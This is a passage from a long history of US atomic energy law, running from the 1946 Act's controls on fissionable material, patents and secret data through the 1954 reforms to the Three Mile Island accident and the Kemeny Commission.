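The Act let the president direct the AEC to hand weapons or fissionable material to the armed forces whenever the national defence seemed to require it. *The President and the Bomb* notes that the law covered custody of the weapons but did not mention the decision to use them. Truman feared that officers might use the bomb too soon and left almost the whole stockpile with the AEC. From Eisenhower's presidency onward the services took custody of nearly every weapon, though only the president could authorise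 their use. Congress had made no substantial change to the law's custody provision.

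## What the 1946 Act reserved to the government: materials, plants, patents and information

Congress opened the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* by acknowledging that nobody could yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect American society, business and politics, and that any law on the subject would need revision from time to time. It nevertheless put the common defence and security ahead of its other aims, which were to improve public welfare, raise living standards, strengthen "free competition in private enterprise" and promote world peace.

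James Newman and Byron Miller, two lawyers who had worked on the law, wrote a year later in *Patents and Atomic Energy* that Congress had tried to match the severity of each control to the activity it covered. In practice, the closer an activity came to making a bomb, the less of it Congress left to anyone except the AEC. The agency also started out very large, because Section 9 transferred to it the weapons, plants, fissionable material, patents and contracts that the government already owned. The New Republic's *Atoms Everybody* (1947) described the AEC as the biggest industrial enterprise in the country, ahead of General Motors and U.S. Steel.

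### Materials, plants and weapons

Section 5 made the AEC the owner of all fissionable material in the United States, including any produced later. Congress let the AEC add other materials to the definition if they could release substantial energy through a chain reaction. Anyone who already owned such material, or who later produced it lawfully in private research, would receive compensation. A laboratory could keep a sample with the AEC's permission, but it remained government property. Sixty days after the Act took effect, it became a crime to possess or transfer fissionable material without authorisation, to import or export it, or to help produce it abroad.

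Under section 4 the AEC became the sole owner of every facility that could produce fissionable material, except research facilities that it judged too small to yield enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Congress defined production to include separating the material from other substances, so the monopoly covered the chemical plants that extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel as well as the reactors. Manufacturers needed a licence even to make specially designed parts for these facilities.

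Private companies could still do much of the work. The AEC could hire them to run its plants, as the Army had, if they accepted frequent inspections and did not subcontract without permission. The president decided each year how much material to produce. Anyone who illegally owned a production plant or produced material faced up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. An offender who intended to injure the United States could be sentenced to life imprisonment or death if the jury recommended it.

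Congress was much less strict about uranium and thorium ore, which the Act called source material. The AEC needed prospectors to find more ore, and nobody could turn it into a bomb without the kind of plant that only the government could own. Anyone could mine on private land, but once the ore left the ground, people needed a licence from the AEC to transfer, receive or export more than trivial quantities. The AEC could guarantee prices, and Congress told it not to demand reports that would discourage independent prospecting.

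The government nevertheless kept strong powers over ore. It could condemn supplies or the land containing them, and inspect deposits without the owner's consent, though it needed consent to explore. Congress also reserved the uranium and thorium in public lands for the United States. If the AEC claimed ore from such land, it would pay the miner for finding and extracting it, plus a profit, but not for the ore's value in the ground. Participants in the bomb project who learned officially where the deposits were could not profit by staking claims there.

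Under section 6 the AEC could do weapons research on its own authority, but it could build bombs only with the president's express consent, which it had to obtain at least once a year. Nobody else could make or acquire an atomic weapon without authorisation. Section 18 defined a "person" to include other agencies of the US government, so these bans applied to the War Department, whose army had built the bomb, as well as to private companies.

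### The licensing route for civilian uses

The Act forbade private ownership of nuclear fuel but allowed some private use, although a history from the Idaho National Laboratory says it forbade both. The AEC could distribute fissionable material for research, medical treatment and licensed industrial uses while remaining its owner. Congress directed it to distribute enough for "widespread independent research", as far as supplies allowed. Neither researchers studying how to use atomic energy nor the makers and users of medical devices needed a licence. The AEC could also give away or sell radioactive by-products, with preference for research and medicine.

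Section 7 set out how industry could be licensed to use atomic energy. Whenever the AEC thought that a non-military use had become practical, it had to send the president a report estimating the social, political, economic and international effects of that use and recommending any further laws. The president would send the report to Congress. After Congress had been in session for ninety days, the AEC could issue licences without a vote of approval, unless Congress had passed a law against them.

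The licences were meant to encourage competition. The AEC could not give any company exclusive rights, and each licence ran for a fixed period and could be revoked. A licensee had to meet safety standards and supply technical information that would help others enter the field. If a licence might help create a monopoly, the AEC had to refuse it or attach conditions after consulting the Attorney General.

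Yet the same section barred licences for any activity that would produce fissionable material, apart from what the Act allowed elsewhere for research and for the AEC's own plants. This ruled out a private power station that ran on ordinary uranium, because its reactor would make plutonium. A reactor that ran on nearly pure uranium-235 would have made very little plutonium, but section 5 barred the AEC from letting any applicant obtain enough fissionable material for a bomb, and a power station of useful size would soon have needed more than that. Together, these provisions made private nuclear power practically impossible, although the Act did not explicitly ban it.

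It is harder to say what section 7 allowed. Newman and Miller admitted that a layman could not be sure, but suggested a small reactor to propel a ship as a plausible example. Congress also provided for nuclear electricity from the government's own reactors. If they produced usable energy while making fissionable material, the AEC could sell the energy to public or private utilities under contracts that required reasonable resale prices.

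Congress did consider civilian use, though the results could suggest otherwise. In the early 1950s, Time's *Atomic Age New Phase* quoted the hopes in the Act's opening section and said they had not come true, since atomic development had mainly produced more bombs. The law was only partly responsible, because in 1946 nobody had built a reactor that could compete with coal and the government wanted plutonium for weapons.

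### Restricted Data

Section 10 defined Restricted Data as all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. The AEC could release any of this data if publishing it would not harm the common defence and security. Because Congress included power, the secrecy rule covered the atomic power industry that section 7 was supposed to make possible. An engineer at an electricity company who worked out a better reactor on paper would have created secret data.

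Other parts of the Act favoured openness. Congress told the AEC to encourage the exchange of scientific ideas and criticism, and barred it from putting secrecy clauses in research agreements beyond what the law required. Under Section 8, any later treaty or international agreement approved by Congress would override conflicting parts of the Act. In 1946 the drafters could still hope that international control would make much of the secrecy unnecessary.

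The penalties depended on the offender's state of mind. A person who disclosed Restricted Data with reason to believe that it would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign country faced up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Someone who intended either result faced up to twenty years and a $20,000 fine, and could be sentenced to death or life in prison if the intent was to injure the United States. The same maximum penalties applied to people who, with either intent, acquired Restricted Data or stole, altered or destroyed certain documents and equipment that contained it.

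Section 16 set a general penalty for breaches of the Act, but Congress excluded the secrecy offences from it. A physicist who published Restricted Data without intending harm or having reason to believe it would do harm had therefore apparently committed no crime. This was some improvement on the May-Johnson bill, although anyone who published a bomb design would have found it hard to claim ignorance of the harm. Prosecutors also needed an express order from the Attorney General. The AEC could ask a court to prevent a violation before it happened, and the government used this power, under a later version of the law, against The Progressive magazine in 1979.

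### Patents

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights to an invention for a limited time in return for describing it well enough for a skilled person to copy it. This disclosure requirement conflicted directly with the secrecy rules. During the war the Commissioner of Patents could hold back applications on military subjects, but Newman and Miller thought this power did not extend to peacetime applications. It also only delayed a patent and gave the government no control over one after it was issued.

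The wartime project had followed the ordinary patent procedure with surprising care. Robert Lavender, a retired Navy captain and the chief patent adviser to the government's wartime research office, told the special committee that the government had filed applications covering the bomb itself. When McMahon asked why, Lavender explained that outside scientists would apply for similar patents as soon as they learned of the bomb, and the first applicant would have an advantage. He assured the senators that few people knew what the applications contained and that the Patent Office kept them in separate safes.

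In section 11 Congress treated inventions according to their use, as the table shows.

| Invention | Effect on patent rights | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Useful solely for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons | No new patents; existing ones revoked | Just compensation for a revoked patent; a possible award for a new invention |
| Useful for these purposes and others | Patent remains valid for the other uses only | Just compensation for the part of an existing patent that was revoked; a possible award for a new invention |
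| Used in atomic research or development | No rights against that use | Just compensation if the patent was older than the Act; nothing for later patents |
| Uses atomic energy for civilian purposes, or is essential to doing so | Patent remains valid, but the AEC must open it to licensees when the Act's aims require this | A reasonable royalty |

The rules in the middle rows could apply broadly. Newman and Miller pointed out that any patented tool in use at Oak Ridge or Hanford, even a hammer or a stepladder, came under the rule for inventions with several uses. Their more realistic example was a high-vacuum pump, used both in isotope separation and in other industries. The patent owner kept the other markets, but the AEC could license rival manufacturers to make the pump for its plants. Newman and Miller expected it to do so only when it had a good reason, because compensation would be difficult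 to work out. The research exception was narrower in one respect. A laboratory could copy a patented cyclotron, a particle accelerator, for its own experiments, but nobody could make copies to sell to other laboratories.

They also found a mistake in how the Act treated medical devices. Congress had exempted these devices from licensing so that doctors could use them freely, but only holders of a section 7 licence could get compulsory access to patents. Someone who invented an atomic device for treating cancer could therefore charge whatever patients and hospitals would pay. The AEC's only remedy was its separate power to buy or condemn any patent or invention in the field.

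### A chemical company in 1947

Suppose a chemical company in 1947 discovered a better solvent for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. It had paid for the research itself and tested the solvent on a small sample of plutonium from the AEC.

The company did not own the sample. It could own the laboratory, as long as the AEC judged that the laboratory could not produce a bomb's worth of plutonium within a reasonable time. It could not own a full-scale plant that used the solvent, because separating plutonium counted as production. Within sixty days of completing the invention, it had to either send the AEC a full description or apply for a patent. Secrecy alone would not have required the report, but the AEC wanted to learn about new methods. The Patent Office had to tell the AEC about relevant applications in any case.

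If the solvent was useful only for separating plutonium, the company could not patent it. If it also purified rare-earth metals, the company could patent it and charge rare-earth producers for using it, but could not stop the AEC from using it on plutonium or demand a royalty for that use. Newman and Miller noted that if the patent would have revealed something secret, the AEC could take it over and guard it until the data were no longer restricted.

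The company could not freely publish its plutonium results. They were Restricted Data from the moment its chemists obtained them, even though the government had not paid for the work or stamped the papers secret. The company could ask the AEC to release them. If it published without permission, its managers would have risked ten years in prison, because they could hardly deny having reason to believe that a foreign government would benefit. An article about rare earths that did not mention plutonium would probably have been safe.

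The company's only important customer for the plutonium process was the AEC, which could buy the solvent, pay for further research, or hire the company to run the process in a government plant. To get a research or production contract, the company had to promise in writing not to let employees see Restricted Data until the FBI had investigated them and the AEC had approved them. It would have needed a licence to manufacture special equipment for the process. It could not sell the process to Britain or Canada, because helping to produce fissionable material abroad was a crime.

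The company could apply for payment to the Patent Compensation Board, which consisted of at least two AEC employees. The board had to consider how useful, new and important the invention was, how much the AEC had used it, whether federal money had helped to develop it, and any defence that a competitor could have raised in a patent lawsuit. It could also consider the company's research costs. An award was discretionary, and the company could not claim just compensation for a patent it had never had. If the company thought the award too small, it had thirty days to appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington, which had to accept the AEC's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them.

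An inventor whose patent was older than the Act was in a stronger position, because the government owed them just compensation. An inventor who rejected the AEC's figure would receive half of it immediately and could sue for more.

Newman and Miller argued that inventors who lost a patent of this kind gave up almost nothing, because only the government could use the invention and the law promised a fair reward. But *Slow Neutrons*, a study of Enrico Fermi's patent on the technique used in reactors, quotes a committee chairman who asked Lavender whether someone might make the greatest invention in the field and receive nothing. Lavender replied that this would happen only if the inventor refused the award. Still, with the government as the only possible buyer, an inventor had very little power to bargain.

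*Incentives & Awards*, a government review from the mid-1970s, counted only 38 cases before the board in about thirty years, 29 of them decided. The median case lasted three years and four months, and one lasted eighteen years. Four large claims, related to billions of dollars' worth of government reactors and enriched uranium, ended in settlements that together cost less than $1 million. One of these claims concerned basic patents on gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium. The review presented the settlements as a success, which they were for taxpayers. So few people applied that it is hard to know whether most inventors were content or thought a claim would not be worth the trouble.

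### Why Congress chose ownership

In a February 1946 letter published by the Truman Library, Truman argued that the disadvantages of a government monopoly on fissionable material were small compared with the danger of letting anyone else own or produce it. Congress could have let companies own the material and appointed a regulator to inspect them. The regulator could punish a company that lost some plutonium or sold it secretly, but by then somebody else might have the material for a bomb. A late discovery would matter much less if the company had lost a few grams of an ordinary dangerous chemical.

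Government ownership was also unusually easy to arrange in 1946 because the government already owned the plants. Congress had no private industry to buy out and mainly had to stop one from forming. Truman called the benefits of atomic energy "the heritage of the people" and wanted them distributed as widely as possible. Many supporters of the patent section preferred a public monopoly because they worried that, without the section, the owner of one essential component could control the whole industry by refusing to license it or by charging too much.

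According to the Idaho National Laboratory's history, the system the Act created was once described as "an island of socialism" within a free-enterprise economy. In 1946 such criticism focused on patents. The American Bar Association, the National Association of Manufacturers and the House Patents Committee objected to the patent provisions, according to Atomic Insights. A former assistant commissioner of patents told May's committee that the patent section came straight from the Soviet constitution, with small changes of wording.

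Newman and Miller replied that a Senate committee of eleven had drafted the compulsory licensing rule and that the Senate had approved it unanimously. They added that Britain had had a similar law since 1883, which was a good answer to the charge of Soviet influence. They also called the section generous to inventors and concluded that it mainly offended people who wanted to use patents to gain a monopoly. That conclusion was unfair to opponents who simply thought that inventors would do less work for a discretionary award than for a patent.

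Critics had a better argument about investment. Atomic Insights writes that no commercial enterprise invested in useful atomic energy until Congress revised the patent section in 1954, and it blames that section for much of the delay. It also suggests that Senator Millikin defended the rules to protect his oil interests. Millikin had been president of an oil company and had shared in oil shale claims, but the article offers no evidence that these interests influenced his vote, and secrecy and public spending were sufficient reasons for a senator to support the section.

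Even without the patent rules, a company that wanted to build a power station in 1947 would have faced the ban on producing plutonium, the limit on fissionable material and the secrecy of reactor designs. Congress changed all of these rules in the same 1954 law, so the later growth of private investment cannot show how much the patent section mattered by itself. According to *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*, an encyclopedia entry, critics were complaining by the early 1950s that the 1946 Act gave private business too small a role, stressed military uses too much and kept too much technical information from other countries.

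## How the government monopoly was loosened, 1947 to 1977

Congress had said in the 1946 Act that it would have to revise the law as atomic energy developed, but was slow to do so. The AEC took over the Army's laboratories, plants and weapons on 1 January 1947, and for years it worked mainly on bombs. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the AEC's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, recommended against developing a hydrogen bomb, partly because making its tritium fuel would use reactors that the AEC needed for plutonium. McMahon, by then chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, pressed for the weapon, and Truman approved it in January 1950.

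### The Joint Committee's power

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy first organised on 2 August 1946, the day after Truman signed the Act, and became fully operative in 1947. The drafters had not settled whether a senator or a representative would chair the committee. It stayed fairly passive until late 1949, then grew into one of the most powerful committees in the history of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 study of whether the same model would suit intelligence oversight, traces that power partly to the statute and partly to habit and personalities.

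Every bill on atomic energy went to the Joint Committee, whose eighteen members in effect did work that Congress normally divides among two committees and a conference. They sent identical reports to the House and Senate, and the second chamber to act usually adopted the first one's text. When the chambers disagreed, they drew the conference committee from the Joint Committee's own members. Only four of the AEC's annual authorization bills needed a conference.

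Secrecy made it hard for anyone else to challenge them. The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and in 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department. Other committees had no comparable access to Restricted Data. Senator Stuart Symington of Missouri had served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the country had or where they were. The military also refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where it kept them overseas. He learned this only after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971.

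From 1951 Congress also required the AEC to put certain decisions before the Joint Committee and wait before acting on them. The members seldom had to block anything, because the commissioners negotiated with them first. The committee's senators questioned nominees to the AEC, and they accepted John McCone as AEC chairman in 1958 only after he assured them that he shared their view of how to run the agency. One of the Joint Committee's few rivals was the House Appropriations Committee, which still had a say over the AEC's funding.

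Some members thought the committee and the AEC had become too close. Craig Hosmer, a California Republican on the committee, complained in 1960 that nobody was sure which policy decisions belonged to the committee and which to the AEC. Symington was shocked by the influence of Hyman Rickover, the admiral behind the Navy's nuclear submarines. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

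The committee's members fought bitterly with Lewis Strauss, who chaired the AEC from 1953 to 1958 and withheld information from them. But they usually wanted the AEC to move faster. The legislators who knew the most about atomic energy were also committed to expanding it, so for many years few people in Congress were both able and inclined to ask whether it was growing too quickly.

### The break with Britain

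The 1946 Act's ban on exchanging information ended the collaboration that Roosevelt had promised Britain during the war. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided that Britain would build its own bomb.

Later that year, Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, the Joint Committee's chairman, learned that the Quebec Agreement also barred the United States and Britain from using the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. They wanted this clause cancelled, and Britain gave it up in January 1948 in return for a limited exchange of technical information, which excluded weapons. Talks on closer cooperation collapsed in 1950 after the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, who had spied at Los Alamos while working there on the British team. His case gave Americans good reason to be cautious.

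Congress first loosened the ban in October 1951. Under *Public Law 235* (1951), the AEC could share Restricted Data with other countries on refining ore, developing reactors and producing fissionable material, but not on designing weapons. The commissioners had to agree unanimously and find the other country's security adequate. The National Security Council had to recommend the exchange in writing, and the president had to find in writing that it would substantially promote American security. The Joint Committee then had thirty days to consider it. The same law let the AEC authorise Americans to help produce fissionable material abroad, which had been a crime since 1946.

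Britain tested its first atomic bomb off Australia in October 1952, without American design help. In 1954 Congress allowed the armed forces to tell allies enough about American weapons to plan and train for their use, but not to tell them how to build the weapons. By the end of 1957 Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, Sputnik. Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed to seek a change in the law. In July 1958 Congress amended it to let the United States exchange weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own, a condition that only Britain met. The two governments signed an agreement the day after the amendment became law.

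The ban lasted in some form for twelve years. It did not stop Britain from getting the bomb, and Britain spent much of that time repeating American work. Under the 1958 condition, an ally had to build weapons independently before it could get help with them.

### Private reactors under licence

By the early 1950s officials had also begun to worry about civilian atomic power. Forecasters expected the country to need it eventually, but not soon. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the urgency to foreign competition. Britain was making progress with power reactors, and Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, warned in 1953 that countries short of energy would drift towards the Soviet Union if it won the "nuclear power race". Eisenhower also wanted to show that the atom had peaceful uses, and said so to the United Nations in December 1953. Companies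 told the Joint Committee that they could do little without access to secret data.

Eisenhower signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* on 30 August, after the House had passed its version by 231 to 154 and the Senate by 57 to 28. In the act, Congress defined a "utilization facility", which uses fissionable material, separately from a facility that produces it. Private companies could now own power reactors under an AEC licence. The government kept title to the fuel, which Congress renamed "special nuclear material", and to any plutonium that formed in it. Congress did not allow companies to own this material until 1964.

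Congress also told the AEC to release more information, and the AEC began issuing permits that let companies' cleared employees read secret reactor data. Inventors could again obtain ordinary patents on civilian uses of atomic energy, but the AEC could require owners of the most important patents to license them to others if they had applied in the first five years. Inventions useful only in weapons remained unpatentable.

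This law introduced the separate construction permit and operating licence. To grant the permit, the AEC needed only "reasonable assurance" that a company could run the plant at that site without undue risk to the public, so companies could start building before they had answered every safety question. This suited a technology that was still changing, but by the time a company applied for the operating licence, it had spent most of the money for the plant.

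Utilities responded cautiously. In 1955 the AEC offered companies that would build demonstration plants free research in its laboratories and seven years' use of fuel without charge. By August five companies or groups had announced plans, two of them without government help. The industry expected nuclear plants to cost much more than coal plants, although Strauss had predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". As late as 1962 only six sizeable power reactors were running. Relaxing the patent rules had evidently not been enough to bring in private money quickly.

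### The Detroit reactor and the Price-Anderson Act

Under the 1954 law, the AEC was responsible for making weapons, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. The conflict between these duties became obvious within two years. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor designed to make more fissionable material than it consumes, within thirty miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that nobody yet had enough information to be sure the reactor would be safe there.

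Strauss told a House committee in June that he would attend the groundbreaking in August, although the AEC had not yet decided on the permit. Murray revealed the experts' doubts the next day. The AEC refused to give the experts' report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to the Joint Committee only if the members kept it confidential. On 2 August the commissioners approved a "conditional" permit by three votes to one. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit on such evidence, but said they did not want to delay an important programme. The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though little radioactive material escaped.

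Clinton Anderson, the New Mexico Democrat who chaired the Joint Committee, asked its staff whether Congress should separate regulation from promotion. They advised against it, mainly because they doubted that a purely regulatory agency could recruit qualified people. Anderson instead proposed making the expert panel permanent, publishing its reports on licence applications and requiring a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked these changes, so he attached them to a bill it badly wanted.

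That bill concerned insurance. Private insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60 million, more than they offered any other industry, but a serious accident might cost far more. General Electric threatened to stop work on a plant near Chicago unless Congress acted. In March 1957 a study by Brookhaven National Laboratory for the AEC estimated that the worst accident could kill about 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, but that such an accident was very unlikely.

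Under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed that August, private insurance paid the first $60 million of claims and the government paid up to $500 million more. No company had to pay anything beyond that $560 million total. An accident that caused $1 billion in damage would have left victims with $440 million in unpaid claims unless Congress voted more money. Anderson wanted to limit the government's commitment to the industry, and he chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily.

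Victims gained a more certain source of compensation than a bankrupt utility could have offered. But the measure mainly helped the industry, as Walker and Wellock note. The $560 million would have covered only 8 per cent of the damage in Brookhaven's worst case. The total was unchanged at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, and Congress raised it greatly in 1988.

### The end of the AEC and the Joint Committee

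In the late 1960s utilities began ordering many more reactors, and the AEC drew criticism on several issues. It refused to regulate the hot water that plants discharged into rivers, arguing correctly that the law covered only radiation. After tests in 1971 cast doubt on the emergency systems meant to cool an overheating reactor, the AEC held 135 days of hearings, which exposed disagreements among its own experts. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's narrow reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act". James Schlesinger, who became chairman soon afterwards, told the industry that the AEC would act as a referee rather than an ally.

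By then critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. Walker and Wellock also attribute the reform partly to the oil embargo of 1973, after which President Richard Nixon asked for an agency that could license plants more quickly. People who wanted stricter regulation and people who wanted faster approvals could therefore both support the reform. In a memorandum in the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), budget officials called the separation of promotion from safety "a reform long sought by many groups".

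Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The NRC took over licensing and safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over most of the AEC's other work, including weapons. Budget officials expected the research agency to have about $4.2 billion and 7,124 employees, and the NRC to have $140 million and 1,900 employees. The research agency became part of the new Department of Energy in October 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC began with the AEC's regulatory staff and the 1954 licensing rules, so the people and procedures changed much less than the organisation.

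The Joint Committee lost power at about the same time. In 1974 the House gave its Interior Committee oversight of civilian nuclear energy, and some of the Joint Committee's own members had begun to doubt its commitment to nuclear power. Congress abolished it on 5 August 1977. The U.S. Code's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* provisions transferred its files to the committees that now had jurisdiction, with duplicates when a subject belonged to more than one committee.

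Congress took eight years to allow private reactors, twelve to restore full sharing with Britain and twenty-eight to create a separate regulator. The first delay probably did little harm, because utilities were still cautious after 1954. The last was more serious, because the Joint Committee's staff had considered a separate regulator in 1956, before most of the country's reactors existed. Each time, Congress acted when a new pressure, such as Soviet competition or an energy shortage, made the old arrangement inconvenient. The Joint Committee was powerful and had a duty to study the law continuously, but this did not lead to quick changes, perhaps because its members had helped create the arrangement and benefited from it.

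### Restricted Data in court

Congress kept the rule on Restricted Data, but for decades the government mostly enforced it by persuasion. In 1950 the AEC asked *Scientific American* to remove material from the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine agreed to burn 3,000 copies it had already printed.

In 1979 the Department of Energy sued to stop *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with about 40,000 readers, from publishing an article on the basic design of a hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, had worked out the design from public sources and interviews. The department argued that the article contained Restricted Data, regardless of where Morland had found the information, but the magazine refused to back down.

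American courts are extremely reluctant to stop publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But in March 1979 Judge Robert Warren granted a temporary injunction against *The Progressive*. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously damage free speech, but wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war. Some of the hearings were secret. Morland and his editors could not attend them because they had refused security clearances, which would have restricted what they could say and write. Their lawyers could attend but could not tell them what they had heard.

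The government dropped the case that September, while an appeals court was considering it, because a newspaper had published similar information. *The Progressive* printed the article in November. The injunction showed that a judge might enforce the rule against a private citizen who had never seen a secret document, but no higher court ruled on whether the Constitution allowed this.

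## The Three Mile Island accident and the Kemeny Commission, 1979

Two days after Judge Warren stopped *The Progressive* from printing Morland's article, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. The plant was one of the private ones that the 1954 law had made possible, and it stood on an island in the Susquehanna River, about ten miles from Harrisburg, the capital of Pennsylvania. Metropolitan Edison, a local utility, ran two reactors there. The one that melted was the second, which had been in commercial service for only three months. Americans had been arguing about nuclear plants for most of the decade. *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), a history that the NRC sponsored, notes that *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-accident at a Californian reactor, had opened in more than six hundred cinemas twelve days before the accident. A physicist in the film warns that a melting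 core could make an area the size of Pennsylvania permanently uninhabitable.

### How the core melted

In a pressurised-water reactor like this one, water carries heat from the fuel to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, the feedwater, to make steam for the turbine. High pressure keeps the reactor's own water from boiling. Operators control the pressure with a pressuriser, a tank of water with a cushion of steam on top. A relief valve above the tank opens if the pressure climbs too high.

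At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, after workers had spent hours trying to clear a blockage in the feedwater system, the feedwater pumps stopped. The turbine shut down automatically and emergency pumps started, but someone had left two valves closed, so no water reached the steam generators for eight minutes. The water in the reactor grew hotter, its pressure rose, and the relief valve opened. Within seconds the control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction, leaving only the heat from the radioactive decay of split atoms in the fuel.

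The valve should have closed when the pressure fell again, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut. The light showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open. Cooling water poured out through the valve for the next two hours and twenty-two minutes.

About two minutes into the accident, pumps designed for such a leak began forcing roughly 1,000 gallons a minute into the reactor. The operators had no instrument that measured the water level around the fuel, so they relied on the level in the pressuriser, which was rising. They had been trained never to let that tank fill completely, because without the steam cushion they would lose control of the pressure. They did not realise that water was boiling inside the reactor and that the steam was pushing water up into the pressuriser. Believing the system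 held too much water, they switched off one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

Other instruments showed signs of a leak, but the control room made them hard to notice. According to a White House fact sheet that Harold Denton (1980), the NRC's director of reactor regulation, later sent to a member of the public, at least 50 alarms were active during normal operation and more than 100 after the reactor shut down.

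The big pumps that circulated water through the reactor then began to shake because they were drawing in steam. The operators turned them off, the last two at 5.41, and the top of the core soon emerged from the water. At about 6.20 a supervisor who had just arrived closed a backup valve and stopped the leak, but nobody immediately restored the full flow of cooling water. The metal tubes around the fuel reacted with steam, which produced more heat and a large amount of hydrogen. That afternoon some of the hydrogen burned inside the containment, the thick concrete building around the reactor. Shortly before 8 p.m. the operators restarted a circulating pump and regained steady cooling.

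Officials thought at first that little fuel, if any, had melted. In 1982 engineers lowered a camera into the reactor and found an empty space where the top of the core had been. Later work showed that about half the core had melted and roughly 20 tons had flowed to the bottom of the steel vessel, which did not rupture.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

Eighteen months earlier, in September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also cut the emergency cooling after they saw the pressuriser level rise. They found the leak after about twenty minutes. Their reactor had been running at only 9 per cent of full power, so it had much less heat to remove and suffered no damage.

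Bert Dunn, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, saw how much worse this could have been. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) reports that thirteen months before the Pennsylvania accident, Dunn wrote a memorandum urging the company to give operators clear instructions not to turn the cooling off. The company sent no new instructions, so the operators in Pennsylvania repeated a mistake that specialists had already analysed. James Creswell, an NRC inspector who had pursued the problems at Davis-Besse, took his concerns to two of the five commissioners less than a week before the accident.

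### Radiation and health

The plant released millions of curies of radioactive gas, mostly xenon, which disperses quickly and does not build up in the body. It released only about 15 curies of radioactive iodine, which is far more dangerous because it collects in the thyroid gland. The containment and the water inside it trapped almost all the rest.

Investigators estimated that the two million people living within fifty miles received an average dose of about 1 millirem, and that no one outside the plant received as much as 100 millirem. People in the area receive roughly 100 millirem from natural sources every year. The President's Commission expected the accident to cause fewer than one extra cancer death among the two million, about 325,000 of whom would die of cancer anyway. It judged that the main health effect was severe but short-lived mental stress.

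These estimates depend on reconstructed doses, because the plant had few monitors and some went off the scale. Steve Wing, an epidemiologist at the University of North Carolina, reanalysed local cancer records in 1997 and found more lung cancer and leukaemia where the plume had probably passed. He argued that earlier researchers had dismissed similar patterns because they assumed the doses were too small to matter. His criticism of their reasoning was fair, but nobody has found independent evidence of doses high enough to cause such an increase so quickly. A University of Pittsburgh team followed more than 32,000 people who had lived within five miles of the plant, and by 1998 their overall cancer death rate was close to the local average. The evidence against a large health effect is stronger than the evidence against a small one.

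### Advice to leave

Metropolitan Edison played down the accident on the first day. On Friday 30 March a helicopter above the plant's chimney measured 1,200 millirem an hour. NRC officials near Washington had just calculated that people on the ground might be exposed to radiation at that rate, and they mistook the measurement for confirmation. They advised the state to evacuate. A county emergency director told radio listeners that an evacuation might be coming, while the state's radiation experts saw no need for one.

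Governor Richard Thornburgh telephoned NRC chairman Joseph Hendrie, who withdrew the advice. Thornburgh first asked people within ten miles to stay indoors. Soon after midday he advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and closed schools in the area. Hendrie told the other commissioners that he and the governor were like "a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions".

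About 144,000 people left, many times more than Thornburgh had advised to go. Over the weekend NRC staff worried that hydrogen trapped in the reactor might explode, and the press reported the danger. On Sunday Carter toured the control room with Denton, whom he had sent to take charge at the site. By then specialists had realised that not enough oxygen could collect to cause an explosion. Walker writes that conflicting information from officials and some exaggerated news reports "whipsawed" residents, who had good reason to be alarmed.

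### The commission

Carter created the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island by executive order on 11 April, two weeks after the accident. Its chairman, John Kemeny, was a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The other eleven members included Bruce Babbitt, the governor of Arizona; Russell Peterson, the president of the National Audubon Society, a conservation group; Lloyd McBride, who led the steelworkers' union; Thomas Pigford, a professor of nuclear engineering; and Anne Trunk, a resident of Middletown, the town nearest the plant. Nobody on the commission ran a nuclear utility or worked for the NRC.

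Carter asked the members to explain the accident and assess the utility, the NRC's regulation of the plant, the emergency response and the information the public had received. He did not ask them whether the country should use nuclear power. In May Congress gave the commission power to subpoena witnesses and take sworn testimony. Lawyers under Stanley Gorinson, the chief counsel, worked with a technical staff and several task forces. They took more than 150 formal depositions and gathered enough material to fill about 300 feet of shelving. Kemeny delivered the report on 30 October, on schedule.

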